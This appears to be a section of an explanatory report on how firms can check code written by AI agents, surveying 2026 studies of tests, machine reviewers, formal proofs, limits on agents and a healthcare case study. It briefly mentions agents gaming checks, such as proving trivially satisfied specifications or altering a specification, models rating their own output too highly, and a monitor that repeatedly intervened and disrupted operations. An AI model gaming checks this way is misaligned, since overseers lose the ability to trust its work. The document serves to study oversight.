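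How well this arrangement works depends on how much the tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed the tests in a standard benchmark. People had screened the original tests for fairness, not completeness. The true share of faulty changes may be less than half of 18.6%, because the stronger tests sometimes demand details that the request never mentioned. But even a third of 18.6% would mean about six faulty changes in every 100 that passed.

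Tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the same agent wrote both. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misunderstands a task, its tests will confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent can write better tests only if it works from the request and doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation from its code or explanations.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how well coding agents perform when nobody checks their work. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of open-source projects. Each request started from the code the previous one had left, and hidden tests graded the result. The agents completed 95% of requests when given them separately, but only 51% of the chains. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake, and a request that built on broken code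 failed about twice as often as one that didn't.

A person may be able to recover part of this loss without reading any code. When the researchers told the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and let it try one repair, it completed 59% of chains. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. Rejecting one correct result in ten lowered completion by at most two percentage points. Repairs sometimes broke other features. The hidden tests in the experiment detected every failure, so a person who tries out a feature and notices only some failures would help less.

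These results also suggest that people should check a change before the agent builds on it. Someone who reviews a sample of changes at the end of the week may find a fault only after a dozen later changes depend on it.

Many developers would not accept passing tests as a substitute for review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which developers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated tests. For changes that restructure code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. These ratings measure trust, and the developers could be wrong about the code's quality. But a team that distrusts the tests will keep reading the code, so the tests won't save it much time.

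### What machine reviewers catch

Some companies already use machines in most code reviews, but findings on how well the machines review code vary widely. In a trial described in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), expert developers complained that some of the machine's comments were irrelevant or completely wrong.

Machine reviewers have improved quickly since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, while a model from five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed. Each review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

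Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company. One reason is that people could see only 23% of the bugs there by looking at the change alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the business or how the program behaved when it ran.

Human reviewers score 50% in the study because the researchers chose half the bugs from those human reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed, so the figure doesn't measure their ability. The study also doesn't measure false alarms, which matter if people have to investigate every comment.

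Three studies from November 2026 asked machines to accept or reject finished code, with very different results:

- Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, used short, self-contained programs. Six models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs and rejected 4% to 6% of the correct ones.
- Shen and colleagues used 90 changes to Django, a large web framework, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Three Claude models accepted 59% of the faulty changes on average and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Letting the models work harder helped, but every setting accepted at least 45% of the faulty changes.
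- Cuadron and Gupta used results from their chains of requests. Ten models judged them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

The main difference is probably the kind of fault. Farrag's programs were small, and each came with a written requirement, so a reviewer had everything it needed. In the other two studies, the code's author had missed the faults, and they had often survived a round of tests. A machine reviewer at a real firm would meet both kinds, but the second kind is what remains after agents test their own work.

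Faulty benchmarks can also make machine reviewers look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reported that models rejected correct code much more often when asked to explain and fix problems. Farrag repeated the study with newer models and found that the original code for checking one set of programs never ran its tests. The newer models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels, but 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels.

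### When reviewers share the author's blind spots

If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults, together they miss 16% when their misses are unrelated, but still 40% when they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model that writes code and a model from the same family that reviews it are closer to the second case. It adds that a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself.

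In an example Yang and colleagues found in Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the code was meant to do.

Using a different model for a second review can catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one.

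In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ability clearly mattered. Two models wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and then reviewed them without running the code:

| Author | Alone | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The weaker author benefited from review by either model, including itself. The stronger author gained nothing from reviewing its own work, and the weaker reviewer made the stronger author's solutions worse by rewriting some that already worked. Reviewers could do this because they had to return a finished program, so a reviewer that only writes comments would do less damage.

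Osmani cites an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 locations the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and Osmani takes this as a strong case for using several different reviewers. But false alarms from different tools would also rarely coincide, and the figure doesn't show how many of the flagged locations were real problems.

A firm should therefore choose a strong reviewer first, and use a model from another company if one is about as good. Models will still tend to rate their own output too highly, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

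### Passing doubtful cases to people

A machine reviewer that is too unreliable to make the final decision can still help people choose which changes to check. Suppose 10 of the firm's 1,000 weekly changes are faulty, and its machine reviewer performs like the average of those Shen and colleagues tested. It would flag about four of the faulty changes and 85 of the correct ones.

People could read those 89 changes in about 30 hours and would stop two faults if they caught half of them. A random sample of the same size would contain about one fault, and they would have an even chance of catching it, so the machine would make each hour of reading more than four times as productive. People might do even better, because most of the correct rejections in the study named the actual defect.

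However, nobody would read the other six faulty changes unless they turned up in a random sample. Monperrus acknowledges that an unsure human reviewer will usually say so, whereas a model may approve the change anyway, and proposes training models to answer "I don't know". That would help when the model is unsure about a faulty change, but not when it confidently approves one. The earlier experiments on AI safety questions are discouraging, because none of the signals tested, including the model's confidence, reliably showed when to prefer a person's answer.

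### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets an exact specification for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tried. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues, without measuring the saving, that an engineer could then check a 25-line specification instead of reading 5,000 lines of code. A real example of this saving is the compiler project in which one expert left most of the proofs unread.

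A person has to notice what the specification leaves out. Suppose it requires only that a program return a list of customers in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an agent could prove that it does. The specification must also require the result to contain exactly the same customers as the original list.

After the proof passes, *KVerus* (2026) still has people judge whether the specification is appropriate and whether others can maintain the proof. *AxDafny* (2026) adds automatic checks that the agent has not changed the specification and that the proof is not empty.

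Cost has also limited the use of formal proof. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that even a simple function may need more lines of formal annotation than of code. Agents can now write much of this annotation, so the remaining work is mostly deciding what to prove. That is manageable for a compiler, a payment calculation or a rule about who can open a file, but much harder for a booking page that customers should find easy to use.

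### Limits on what an agent may change

A firm can also limit the harm an agent can do. It can keep agents away from customers' data, require a person to approve each release, or cap the number of changes an agent makes in a day. The firm sets these limits once, so they take little attention. If a limit reduces the loss from each error, reviewing a change becomes less valuable, so the firm can reasonably review less.

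At Meta, the daily cap for one type of agent task ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes, with higher caps for tasks with good safety records. If an agent repeats a fault in every change and a person notices after one day, engineers have 10 changes to repair under the lowest cap and up to 2,000 under the highest. Meta's figures don't show how much of its low incident rate comes from these caps.

Limits on access restrict what the agent does, but not what its code does after release. An agent that can't open the customer database can still write a faulty billing program, which will have access to the database once the program is in use. The firm therefore still needs some check on the code.

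### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a project that combined several of these arrangements. A woman without formal software training used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice now relies on for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She could not have written it herself, so she could not supervise the agents by reading every line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and examined six months of project records.

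She kept control of the decisions that had lasting effects. She described each feature, approved or revised the agent's approach, tried the result on a private copy of the system, and decided whether to release it. She also chose which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions. The agents had no access to live data.

Instead of reading the code, she relied on automated tests and a separate reviewing agent. Other agents, which had not seen the development conversations, audited larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question separately to models from several companies. She also had faults deliberately recreated to check that the tests would catch them.

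The researchers compared her checks with four public lists of security requirements and common weaknesses that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items. That is impressive for someone without training, but having a check for a weakness doesn't prove that the check works.

Several of the checks failed:

- Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
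- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and the other 80 passed, such a report would show 100%.
- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

Her testing worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly. The failures occurred where she had to rely on software reports. She had full authority over the system, but meaningful oversight also requires observation, which she lacked in those places. More reviewing agents would not necessarily have helped, because she would have had to judge their reports too. It would have been better to test the outcome directly, for example by restoring a backup to a spare machine, which shows whether the backup is usable without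 requiring her to understand the code.

The case shows that a person can direct a working system without reading its code, but it does not show that the system is safe. It covers one operator and one platform, and the operator helped design the process, which may have made her account too favourable. The researchers checked her claims against the records where they could, but they did not measure how many faults remained or whether the platform complied with health-privacy law. The everyday reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed some of the same faults.
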